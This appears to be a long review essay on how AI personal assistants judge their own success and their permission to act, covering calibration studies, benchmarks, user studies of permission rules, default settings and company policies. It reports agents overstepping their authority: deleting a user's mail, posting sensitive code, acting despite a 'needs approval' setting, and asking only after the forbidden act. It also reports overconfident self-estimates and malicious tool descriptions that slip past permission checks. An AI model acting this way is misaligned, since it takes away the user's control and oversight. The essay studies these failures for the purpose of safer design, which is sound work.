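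Looking at finished work can make an agent's estimate of success less accurate. In one task, an agent that had seen only the problem put the chance of success at 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. An agent that had read the proposed code put it at 82%, and the code failed. An assistant could be overconfident in the same way about a fluent draft email addressed to the wrong person.

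Those models date from late 2025, and newer ones do not all err in the same direction. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on a programming benchmark by an average of 20 percentage points, while Opus 5 usually underrated its own, typically by more than 10. A correction that suits one model could therefore make its successor's estimates worse. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before starting. All were overconfident, by 13 to 41 points, and the smaller models were further off.

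Calibration also varies with the task. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a short quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and answered 97.1% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and answered only 84.3% correctly. In a harder test, agents had to assemble answers from a folder of financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 82.9% correctly even when the folder held only the relevant documents, and Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Searching years of email for the terms of a deposit is more like this document test than the chart quiz.

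One reason may be the tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.86 without a search engine to 0.97 after the model was trained to use one. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 0.97 without code to 0.87 after the model was trained to run it. Search results can look relevant and still be wrong, whereas running a calculation often exposes a mistake. A personal assistant searches a lot. It can sometimes check its work, for instance by rereading a calendar entry after changing it, but this shows only that the change took effect.

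A model may not act in line with the probability it states, even when that probability is sensible. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 frontier models to forecast things that nobody could reliably predict, such as whether a share price would rise over ten trading days. The models could answer, search the web or decline. When the questions included more professional-looking market data, the models went from answering 6.5% of the time to 54.0% on average, while their stated probabilities barely changed. In a related test, invented data had about the same effect as real data. The models varied widely, with four never answering and three answering regardless of the data. For the models that did respond to the data, this is a further reason to let separate software apply the threshold.

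### Ways to improve calibration

The easiest way to improve calibration is to change the prompt. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving a confidence estimate, calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The longer review raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount, so it didn't help distinguish them. A statistical correction fitted to known outcomes reduced that model's calibration error to 0.01.

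*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting an agent's confidence scores before treating them as probabilities. Uncorrected scores are useful only for ranking. The paper also suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it.

King and colleagues break "the task succeeded" into smaller claims that a model can check against the record of the run. If an assistant has rescheduled a dentist's appointment, the claims might be that the new time is free, that the calendar shows it and that the dentist has confirmed it. One model marks whether the evidence supports each claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. A model then estimates each claim's probability, and the software multiplies them. With illustrative values of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, overall confidence is about 0.56, and the user can see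 that the missing confirmation is the main reason it is low.

This method had the lowest calibration error of those tested on all three benchmarks, including one of office workflows, and its best version cost $0.04 to $0.07 per estimate. The multiplication assumes that the claims are independent given the record, which is only an approximation. Because the method needs a finished run, it is better suited to checking completed work than to deciding whether to begin.

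Developers can also train a model to give better estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had an agent state its confidence at every step and rewarded it according to how the whole task ended. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the true chance of success is 0.8, stating 0.95 gives an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95², or about 0.18. Stating 0.8 gives 0.16, the lowest possible, so the agent does best by stating the true probability.

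In simulated household tasks, this training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. In a simulated online shop, where the agent trained on recorded runs, the ranking score rose from 0.46 to 0.85. Part of that gain came from simpler clues, since a predictor given only the step number and output length scored 0.80 in the shop. In the household tasks, the trained agent became better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Xuan and colleagues also rewarded accurate confidence and cut calibration error by up to 68% in search tasks. Both studies trained small models, so the gains may differ in size for frontier assistants.

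Training and correction both require knowing which outcomes were right. Tests establish this for code, but a personal assistant would have to learn it from its user, who may leave an action in place because she approves of it or because she hasn't noticed it. Counting every action she doesn't undo as a success would teach the assistant to be overconfident.

All these methods estimate the likelihood of success. An assistant perfectly calibrated about success could still have deleted Emily's promotions, because it would have correctly predicted that the deletion would work and do no harm. A separate test is needed to measure whether models detect when they lack permission.

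### How models judge permission

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each includes an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times, for a total of 7,800 judgments. Three computer science students with AI experience independently labelled the same scenarios.

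The core of the benchmark is 48 matched pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair are meant to differ only in scope, stakes, reversibility or visibility, with 12 pairs for each feature. In one scope pair, the proposed action is to move a meeting to 3 pm, and the user has either asked for exactly that or said "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find." The table shows the change in how often the models, and the majority of the annotators, chose to act.

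| What changed within the pair | Models (percentage points, lowest to highest effect) | Annotators' majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the user no longer asked for the action | −78.3 to −100 | −8.3 |
| Stakes: a mistake would do more harm | 0 to −65.0 | −10.0 |
| Reversibility: the user can no longer undo the action | −16.7 to −63.3 | −10.0 |
| Visibility: other people will see the result | +1.7 to −16.7 | 0 |

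Scope had by far the largest effect on the models. In the calendar pair, all ten models stopped choosing to act when the user asked only for a review. Across the scope pairs, the share of individual annotator votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, but a majority of annotators still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 cases where the user had not requested the action. Pochampally concludes that models treat scope as a fixed limit, while the annotators treated it as a matter of judgment.

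The other rows are less reliable. Of the 24 pairs for stakes and reversibility, 13 also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes shrinks from 41.7 points to 12.0, while Claude Opus 4.8's grows from 65 to 100. The majority of annotators would have acted in only 10% of the low-stakes versions, so higher stakes could not lower that rate much.

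The annotators are also a weak standard for what users in general would want, because three students cannot settle how broadly people read a request, and these three often disagreed. They all agreed on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on 7. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.543 for whether to act at all and 0.437 for the choice among all four responses.

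High agreement with the annotators can also be misleading. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looked for 15 phrases suggesting missing information and 14 words suggesting risk. If it found neither, it chose to act. This rule matched the annotators' majority on 69.1% of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, whose scores ranged from 50.6% to 73.4%. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, and in the calendar pair it gave the same answer to both instructions. The comparison favors the rule, because Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios, but it shows that a system can score high without taking into account what the user asked for.

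Presenting a decision in five equivalent wordings also changed how often the models chose to act, by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B but by at most 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

A follow-up test gives reason to doubt that models can be relied on to stay within their authority without supervision, despite their strict line on scope. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools, and they could ask the user a question at any time. All ten models asked for permission less often than they had when judging proposed actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from 47.5% of judgments to 4.2% of tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 40.0% to 6.7%. The drop was small for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 19.2% to 15.8%.

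The cause of the drop is unknown because the two tests differed in several ways. When the models had to act, nobody showed them a proposed action or mentioned permission, and they had to construct the tool call themselves. A model that didn't ask hasn't always overreached, since it may have found a narrower action that needed no permission. But a developer who tests an assistant only by asking what it would do could easily overestimate how often it will check with its user.

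Models did much better when the rules were explicit. In one test, three models received written policies, such as one that allowed the assistant to reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Their accuracy, averaged over cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. All six errors were unnecessary questions. In a separate study, models from five families acted in only 2 of 600 cases where a policy required approval. When the simulated user refused permission, no model took the refused action in any of 268 valid runs. The cases were short and artificial, but they suggest that the models' main difficulty is working out unstated limits. A user can remove some of that difficulty by stating her limits in advance.

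### How often agents overreach

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, AuthorizationBench, tests what agents do when nothing stops them. It expands 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks in areas such as personal life, travel, shopping, finance and healthcare. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions that count as overreach. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum but not post there from her account. In the run the paper describes, the agent finds the right fix but also publishes sensitive code in a forum reply.

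In every test, the agent can overreach, but it can also finish the job without doing so. A simulated user answers questions and refuses any forbidden action the agent proposes, but never volunteers a warning. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at low and high reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its calls. Agents overreached in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. A model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on overreach.

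The tasks derive from known failures, and each contains some pressure towards the forbidden action, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient approved procedure, so the 19.2% is not an estimate of how often an assistant overreaches in ordinary use. The list of forbidden actions can also miss other kinds of overreach, which would make the count too low. Comparisons within the benchmark are more informative than the overall rate.

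Across the 24 combinations, completing tasks was not correlated with staying within authorization. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks but had the highest rate of overreach of the four models. Of all completed runs, 19.1% contained an unauthorized action. An assistant can therefore exceed its authority on a job that it was justifiably confident it would finish.

More reasoning barely changed the overall rate of overreach, which was 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Longer reasoning can help a model notice a limit, but it can also lead it to justify crossing one. The benchmark does not show whether either happened in these runs.

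Agents also did not reliably hold back when overreach would do harm. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overreached in 17.9% of runs where the forbidden action would directly harm safety or privacy and in 20.8% where it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another 87 pairs, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in their surroundings (17.6%), so a defence aimed only at attackers would leave much of the problem in place.

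Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. This does not prove that asking prevents overreach, because some tasks may both invite questions and make the limits easier to see. The simulated user also read every question and never approved a forbidden action, which a busy person can't be expected to do.

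The timing of agents' questions is another reason for caution. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both asked the user something and overreached, every question came after the first unauthorized action, too late for the user to prevent it. For example, an assistant might delete five emails without permission and only then ask whether it may delete more.

### Permission as an input or as a limit

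Tang and colleagues' agent uses its confidence only to choose among permitted actions. An agent could instead treat permission as one factor in an action's expected benefit. It would then take an instruction as evidence of what the user wants, and count it as a drawback of acting without permission that she may feel she has lost control. A large enough benefit could outweigh that drawback.

The case for treating permission as an input begins with the fact that people don't list every step when they give instructions. An assistant that demanded explicit approval for each step would be useless. If Emily asks for a summary of her unread mail, she has clearly allowed the assistant to open it. The annotators in DelegationBench often accepted actions that went further than the instruction. A user may also be annoyed if her assistant reports an obvious double booking instead of fixing it.

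The case for a limit draws on how people delegate to each other. Zhang and colleagues cite American agency law, under which an agent acts on a principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". They argue that exceeding the agreed scope damages trust even when no harm follows, and that the user may have to answer for what her assistant did. On this view, Emily can legitimately complain that her assistant deleted the promotions, even though she would have deleted them herself, because she asked for suggestions so that she could decide.

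The two views recommend the same action more often than one might expect, provided that the assistant can ask. Suppose the user would give up k minutes to avoid having it act without permission. In the earlier notation, where L is the loss from a wrong action and c the cost of a question, acting without asking is better only if

(1 − p)L + k < c

As before, the benefit of the action doesn't affect the decision. If a question takes half a minute and being consulted is worth more than half a minute to Emily, the assistant should ask even when it is certain that she wants the action. A designer who counts permission as an input and weights it realistically would therefore still have the assistant ask her before deleting anything.

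The views diverge when the user can't answer in time. Suppose she is on a long flight and the assistant learns that her hotel has no room for her. It could book the last room nearby, which is non-refundable. Suppose also that the booking saves her 100 minutes if she wants it and loses her 300 if she doesn't, and that acting without permission counts as a further loss of 30 minutes. At a stated confidence of 95%, the expected benefit is 95 − 15 − 30, or 50 minutes, so the assistant should book. If it is right only 80% of the time when it states 95%, the expected benefit is actually 80 − 60 − 30, a loss of 10 minutes.

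The strongest practical reason to prefer a limit is that if confidence can override permission, an overconfident assistant will override it most often, and will do so when nobody is available to correct it. The calibration measurements give little assurance that the stated 95% would be accurate. But a limit will leave the user without a room if the assistant is right about the hotel. She can reduce that risk by giving conditional permission before she leaves, for example to book a room for up to $200 if the hotel cancels and she doesn't reply within an hour.

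The assistant still has to interpret a limit, which unavoidably involves some use of probability. "Clean up my downloads" may or may not include moving old files to the trash. The assistant has to estimate what the user meant, which is different from estimating whether she would be pleased with the result. The estimated chance that Emily would be pleased was high, but hardly anyone would read "suggest" as "delete". Pochampally mentions, as one possible explanation, that some of the annotators' tolerance may also come from reading the instructions broadly rather than from believing that permission doesn't matter.

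An assistant that is unsure how far an instruction extends can often start with a step that any reading would allow, such as listing the old files, and ask about the rest. Past approvals are of limited help in interpreting an instruction. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an approval can mean something different from one day to the next, even when the task looks the same. A user who let the assistant delete old downloads last month may now be keeping similar files for a dispute with a shop. Her earlier approval is good evidence about her habits, but it does not authorize the next deletion unless she gave it as a standing rule.

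## Default settings and rules that users write

A standing rule works only if the software recognises the actions it covers and the user chooses an answer that really settles something.

### From an action to a rule

Most people think about permissions in terms of consequences, such as spending money or deleting a file, but an assistant's software deals in tool calls with technical names. Yan built a program to connect the two. It sits between the assistant and the services the assistant uses, and works in four steps:

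1. When the assistant connects to a service, the program receives a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. A language model labels each tool by what it can do (read, change, delete, send, spend and so on), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. The program stores these labels.
2. When the assistant calls a tool, the program looks up the user's rules for that tool's labels. Each rule is "allow", "ask" or "never".
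3. If several rules match, the strictest one applies.
4. The program carries out the call, shows the user an approval prompt, or blocks the call. The user also gets a prompt if no rule matches, if the model returns no usable labels, or if its confidence in them is low.

Suppose a user has set reading private data to "allow" and sending to "ask". If the assistant uses a tool that emails her bank statement to her accountant, both rules match and she gets a prompt. If she changes the rule for private data to "never", the program blocks the email, even if she has just asked for it.

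When rules conflict, applying the strictest one is cautious, but it makes exceptions hard to write. "Never delete anything" would override "delete duplicates without asking", so a user who wants both needs another way to mark the exception.

### When the label is wrong

To check the model's labels, Yan had three people independently label each of 120 tools from a collection of 538. They largely agreed. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the sample was harder than a typical one. After Yan refined the instructions on 20 of the tools, the model labelled the other 100. It got the main action right for 90% of them, but its full set of action labels matched the human labels for only 69%.

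The model got the full set of action labels right for 72.5% of the 120 tools. Of two simpler methods, a program that looked for words such as "delete" in a tool's name or description was right for 43.3%, and one based on broad "read", "write" and "admin" permissions was right for 16.7%.

A tool that can both edit and delete files will get past a "never delete" rule if the model labels it only as an editing tool. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised the needless interruptions to 7%. This helped so little because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. Yet when the model classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, it gave five of them different action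 labels.

The program stores its labels, so a mislabeled deletion tool would get past the rule every time the assistant used it. Each label also applies to a whole tool rather than to a particular call, so if one tool both archives and deletes mail, "never delete" would stop the archiving too. These tests used honest descriptions, but the maker of a malicious tool could write a misleading one. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A user who never wants her mail deleted would be safer connecting the assistant to her account without permission to delete, where the service offers that choice.

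### What users do with the rules

Even with perfect labels, the rules protect the user only if she writes useful ones. Yan tested this in the simulated-day experiment with 113 US residents. The labels were fixed and checked in advance, so classification errors could not affect the results.

Everyone saw the same 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, buying travel insurance and a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, and reading bank transactions and private messages.

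One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a model checked the actions automatically, letting eight run and referring ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

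| | Approve every action | Automated check | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Prompts about overreach that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. The gap with the automated-check group was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, the assistant completed most of the required actions.

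The main reason is that participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". They chose "never" 16 times and "allow" 10 times, and 16 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and when prompted, participants approved most of the overreach. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133. The other 15 went ahead under "allow" rules.

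The rules did not save much effort either. People who wrote rules saw about seven fewer prompts each than people who approved everything, but five of those seven were for actions that no category covered, so the rules themselves settled only about two actions per person. Writing the rules took roughly half a minute, and the difference in total time between the two groups was too uncertain to count as a saving. If people kept the same rules for a second day and answered prompts at the same speed, they would spend about 98 seconds on decisions instead of 142.

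It isn't clear why people with standing rules approved more. Part of the reason could be that those who felt strongly had chosen "never" and so saw no prompts. But this can't fully explain the difference, because even counting those people, the assistant read private messages for 19 of the 35 people with standing rules (54%), compared with 12 of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action (35%). People who have just written rules may feel protected and look less closely at the prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

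Broad categories explain some of the reluctance to commit. "Spend money" covered both the $35 airport ride that the user needed and a lounge pass that she didn't. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples from each category. When people in the rules group gave the two examples different answers, "ask" was a sensible compromise, and 53 of 66 such cases became "ask" rules. But people also hesitated when their answers agreed. Only half of the 22 cases in which a participant had answered "never" twice or "allow" twice became the matching rule. Some participants also changed their minds later. When the assistant asked them about 56 actions that they had said it should never take, they approved 24.

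Yan counts everything outside the assigned task as overreach, but approving such an action isn't necessarily a mistake. A user who reads about the $12 insurance and decides she wants it has authorized the purchase. The experiment shows that "ask" rules do little to keep an assistant to its task, but not how many of their approvals users would regret.

Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A designer therefore can't rely on users' reports of feeling in control to judge whether permission settings work.

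The study has other limits. The day was simulated, the session took about 11 minutes, and approving a bad action had no consequences. At first the software assigned people to groups at random, but Yan later recruited extra participants only for the group with standing rules, who made up 19 of its 35 members. Without them, the gap with the group that approved everything was 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result. The three designs also differed in several ways, so it is hard to say which feature was responsible. Yan registered the analysis in advance but is the sole author. One small study is not enough to conclude that standing rules generally weaken protection.

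Yan suggests showing people which actions would trigger prompts, and how often, before they choose "ask". The software could also propose narrower rules. For example, after a user approves several messages to her sister, it could offer to allow messages to that address but keep asking about new recipients. Rules can also limit the amount or the type of data.

Narrow rules take more work to write than broad ones, and even developers often write rules that allow almost any command. Some researchers want users to state their rules in ordinary language instead. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found six that work this way. Another five predict the rules from the request and its context instead of asking users for them. Both approaches save users effort, but a model may misread a user's rule or predict the wrong one. Models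 followed explicit written policies almost perfectly in DelegationBench's short cases, so getting users to commit to a clear rule may be harder than getting models to follow one.

### What people say they want to delegate

A company that sets defaults for millions of people needs to know what most of them would choose. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 task descriptions, five for each of nine areas of life, and each participant read one randomly chosen description from each area. The main question was how much of each task the participant would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

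People were most willing to delegate travel, with an average of 2.40, and communication, with 2.37. Household tasks averaged 2.09 and personal finance 2.07, while mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51. People disagreed sharply about some areas, such as personal finance, where 17.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 18.7% were "none". Any single default there would be wrong for a large group.

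Trust was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. A person who rated their trust in the AI agent one point higher on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. People who had already used AI for the same task also wanted more automation. Privacy concerns varied a lot between areas, but they did not predict this preference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors. These are correlations, so they don't show that earning users' trust would make them delegate more.

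Participants who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% included a request for it to carry out the task or produce the finished result, 66.2% included a request for help or suggestions, and 25.6% included both. One person wanted it to find an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and say that participants often favoured it. However, only 8.8% of the answers included an explicit request to review or approve the AI's work or to make the final decision. More people may have expected this without saying so, since the question did not mention approval.

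The survey is only a rough guide to permission settings, because it sorted tasks by topic. Comparing flights and paying for one both count as travel, but they have very different consequences. The participants also judged imaginary assistants, and 61.9% of them already had a positive attitude towards AI.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech give five tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the assistant and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

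| Task | Wanted it to ask first | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 4.65 | 3.10 |
| Compare three internship offers | 2.50 | 3.95 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 2.55 | 3.85 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | 2.40 | 3.80 |

The email stands out even though choosing the wrong file to submit could have done more harm. The assistant only identified the file, so the student could check it before submitting anything, but the email had already reached somebody else. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want to be asked, and suggest that what matters is whether an action is irreversible and visible to others. Only one task had both features, so the study can't show which matters more.

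All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without checking with them, although most thought the text was adequate or good. One had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written but still felt that "there should exist a guardrail" before the final step. Pochampally and colleagues call it delegation regret when a user accepts that the work was competent but wishes the assistant had asked first. It also occurred with a harmless action in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the assistant had saved a file without telling them.

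This version of OpenClaw sent mail without a preview, so the students were partly reacting to one product's design. They all did the tasks in the same order. They also studied computer science, so they may be more comfortable with such assistants than most people. Even so, in a survey of the 64 students from which the participants were drawn, only 6% preferred full delegation, while 42% were comfortable sharing control and 33% preferred mostly manual control.

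People who want to be asked may not answer carefully. Yan's participants also preferred to be asked, but they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them.

### Why the preset option matters

In Yan's experiment no option was preselected, so everyone had to choose. Real products usually come with a default setting, and many people leave it unchanged. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that preselecting an option made people considerably more likely to end up with it. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. By a standard conversion, if half of people would pick an option that they had to select themselves, about 77% would have it if it were preset.

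The effect of defaults varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the preset option. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and users could plausibly see a permission setting either way. A user who finds "allow" already selected may assume that the company has judged it safe. None of this research concerned AI assistants, though, and people may change a setting more readily after an assistant has sent an unwanted email.

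### Four candidate defaults

Yan's 18 actions can be used to compare four possible defaults. For this comparison, searches, calendar changes, notes and moving mail to the trash count as reversible, while messages, calls, posts, purchases and deletions count as irreversible. Reading private data changes nothing, so a simple test of reversibility would allow the assistant to do it without asking.

| Default | Prompts | Overreach that happens without a prompt |
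|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 18 | None |
| Act if the user can reverse it, otherwise ask | 10 | Reading bank transactions and private messages |
| Spend up to $40 a day, ask about everything else | 17 | None, or the travel insurance |
| Act on what the user requested, ask about the rest | 7 | None, if the assistant recognises every unrequested action |

If the assistant asks before every action, the user sees everything it does, but she has to approve even a search of her own inbox. How well this default works also depends on how carefully she reads the prompts.

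Letting the assistant take any reversible action without asking removes nearly half of the prompts, and doesn't require knowing what the user asked for. This default needs a separate rule for private data, because although an assistant can restore a message from the trash, it can't undo having read the user's bank transactions, especially if it has already used them in a reply to somebody else.

A budget limits how much money the user can lose, but it doesn't show the assistant which purchases the user wants. With a limit of $40 per day, an assistant that books the $35 ride first has to ask before buying the $12 insurance, as the user would want. Some of Yan's participants saw the two purchases in the opposite order, in which case the assistant would buy the insurance and then have to ask about the ride the user needs. If the $40 limit applied to each purchase instead, the assistant could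 buy the ride, the insurance and the $25 lounge pass without asking, for a total of $72.

Acting only on what the user requested needs the fewest prompts, but somebody has to decide what the request covers. The automated check in Yan's experiment caught all seven cases of overreach, but it also held up three required actions: the ride, deleting a duplicate itinerary, and moving an advertisement to the trash. People may also want a last look at an irreversible action even when they asked for it, as with the student who had told OpenClaw to send an email.

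Combining two of these defaults works better than using any one alone. The assistant would act without asking only if the user requested the action and can reverse it, which covers six of the 18 actions. It would ask before the five requested actions that are irreversible. It could list the seven unrequested actions as suggestions and take only those the user picks, which would leave her five prompts to answer.

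Nobody has tested this arrangement on these participants, and urgent suggestions would still need a prompt. Most people approved the call to the airport, for example, and a suggestion to confirm a flight is useless if the user reads it after the flight has left.

### What companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. The company's fundamental rules come first, followed by its system-level instructions, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Below these are guidelines that the model can set aside when the context calls for it. Text from websites, documents and tool results has no authority by default.

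The document's examples of misunderstandings include an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop." OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. It also wants the model to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world.

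Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, though they think rules can make sense where errors would be severe enough. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out any others it notices but need not fix them. By the same reasoning, an assistant moving one meeting should mention a double booking later in the week without changing it.

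Askell and colleagues also want Claude to be more careful with instructions that loosen its defaults than with those that tighten them. This suits permissions, because an assistant that wrongly believes its user wants to be asked about purchases wastes a few seconds of her time, while the opposite mistake could lose her money. But they also insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* illustrates this balance with an assistant submitting receipts from a business trip. When the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the assistant might realise that it doesn't know the limit and ask whether to look up the company's policy.

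For everyday tasks, both approaches would probably lead the model to do what the user asked, be careful with anything irreversible, and ask when the request is unclear. Both also depend on the model to judge correctly which actions are irreversible and which requests are unclear. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude.

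Users have reason to put an important rule in the settings instead of typing it into the conversation. Under OpenAI's ranking, a later instruction from the user replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, so an assistant might treat "clear out this folder" as overriding last week's "ask before deleting anything". ChatGPT also drops part of a conversation that grows too long for the model to process, and the user may not know which messages remain available to the model. Yan recounts that in the 2026 incident in which an assistant kept deleting a user's email, the user had told it to "confirm before acting". Software that checks every deletion against a stored setting doesn't depend on the model retaining or interpreting such a message.

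### What the products do

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tested the permission settings of several assistants on new accounts and found that ChatGPT had very different defaults in its two modes. The ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a browser on a remote computer, they found no permission settings for the browser, and ChatGPT freely took actions that needed approval in chat mode, such as opening Gmail.

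Claude's chat app offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". These resemble Yan's "allow", "ask" and "never", but "Needs approval" did not always lead to a prompt. Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and when Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. The user had chosen to give approval herself, and she could prevent the model from deciding for her only by blocking or disconnecting the tool. However, an unsent draft does little harm, and many people would find a prompt about it annoying.

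Mistral, a French AI company, describes a more restrictive default for the agents in its assistant, Le Chat. According to its undated help page *Do agents make autonomous decisions or take actions on my behalf?*, the agents use a connected calendar or mailbox only when the user tells them to in the conversation, and they don't run in the background or schedule tasks. Acting almost only on request makes surprises less likely, but it also rules out much of what people might want from a personal assistant, such as watching for a cancelled flight overnight.

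Defaults can change quickly. In Michael and Roesner's tests, Claude asked for approval by default, apart from lapses such as the email draft. On October 22, Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would soon start in auto mode, where an automated check replaces most approval prompts. The company had made the same change to its coding assistant in August, moving users who had never picked a default to auto mode. Those who had picked a different default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

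## Approval prompts and the automated checks replacing them

Anthropic defends the switch to auto mode with evidence that people pay little attention to approval prompts. Nearly all of that evidence comes from the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, where a developer may answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

### How saying yes becomes a habit

Most prompts concern harmless actions, which users will approve whether or not they read the prompt carefully. Reading therefore seems to make no difference, and users pay less attention, a decline called approval fatigue. Suppose a user answers 100 prompts a day and one action in 500 is harmful. She will see a harmful one about every five days, after approving some 499 others with no bad result. It appears in the same box with the same button, which she is now used to clicking.

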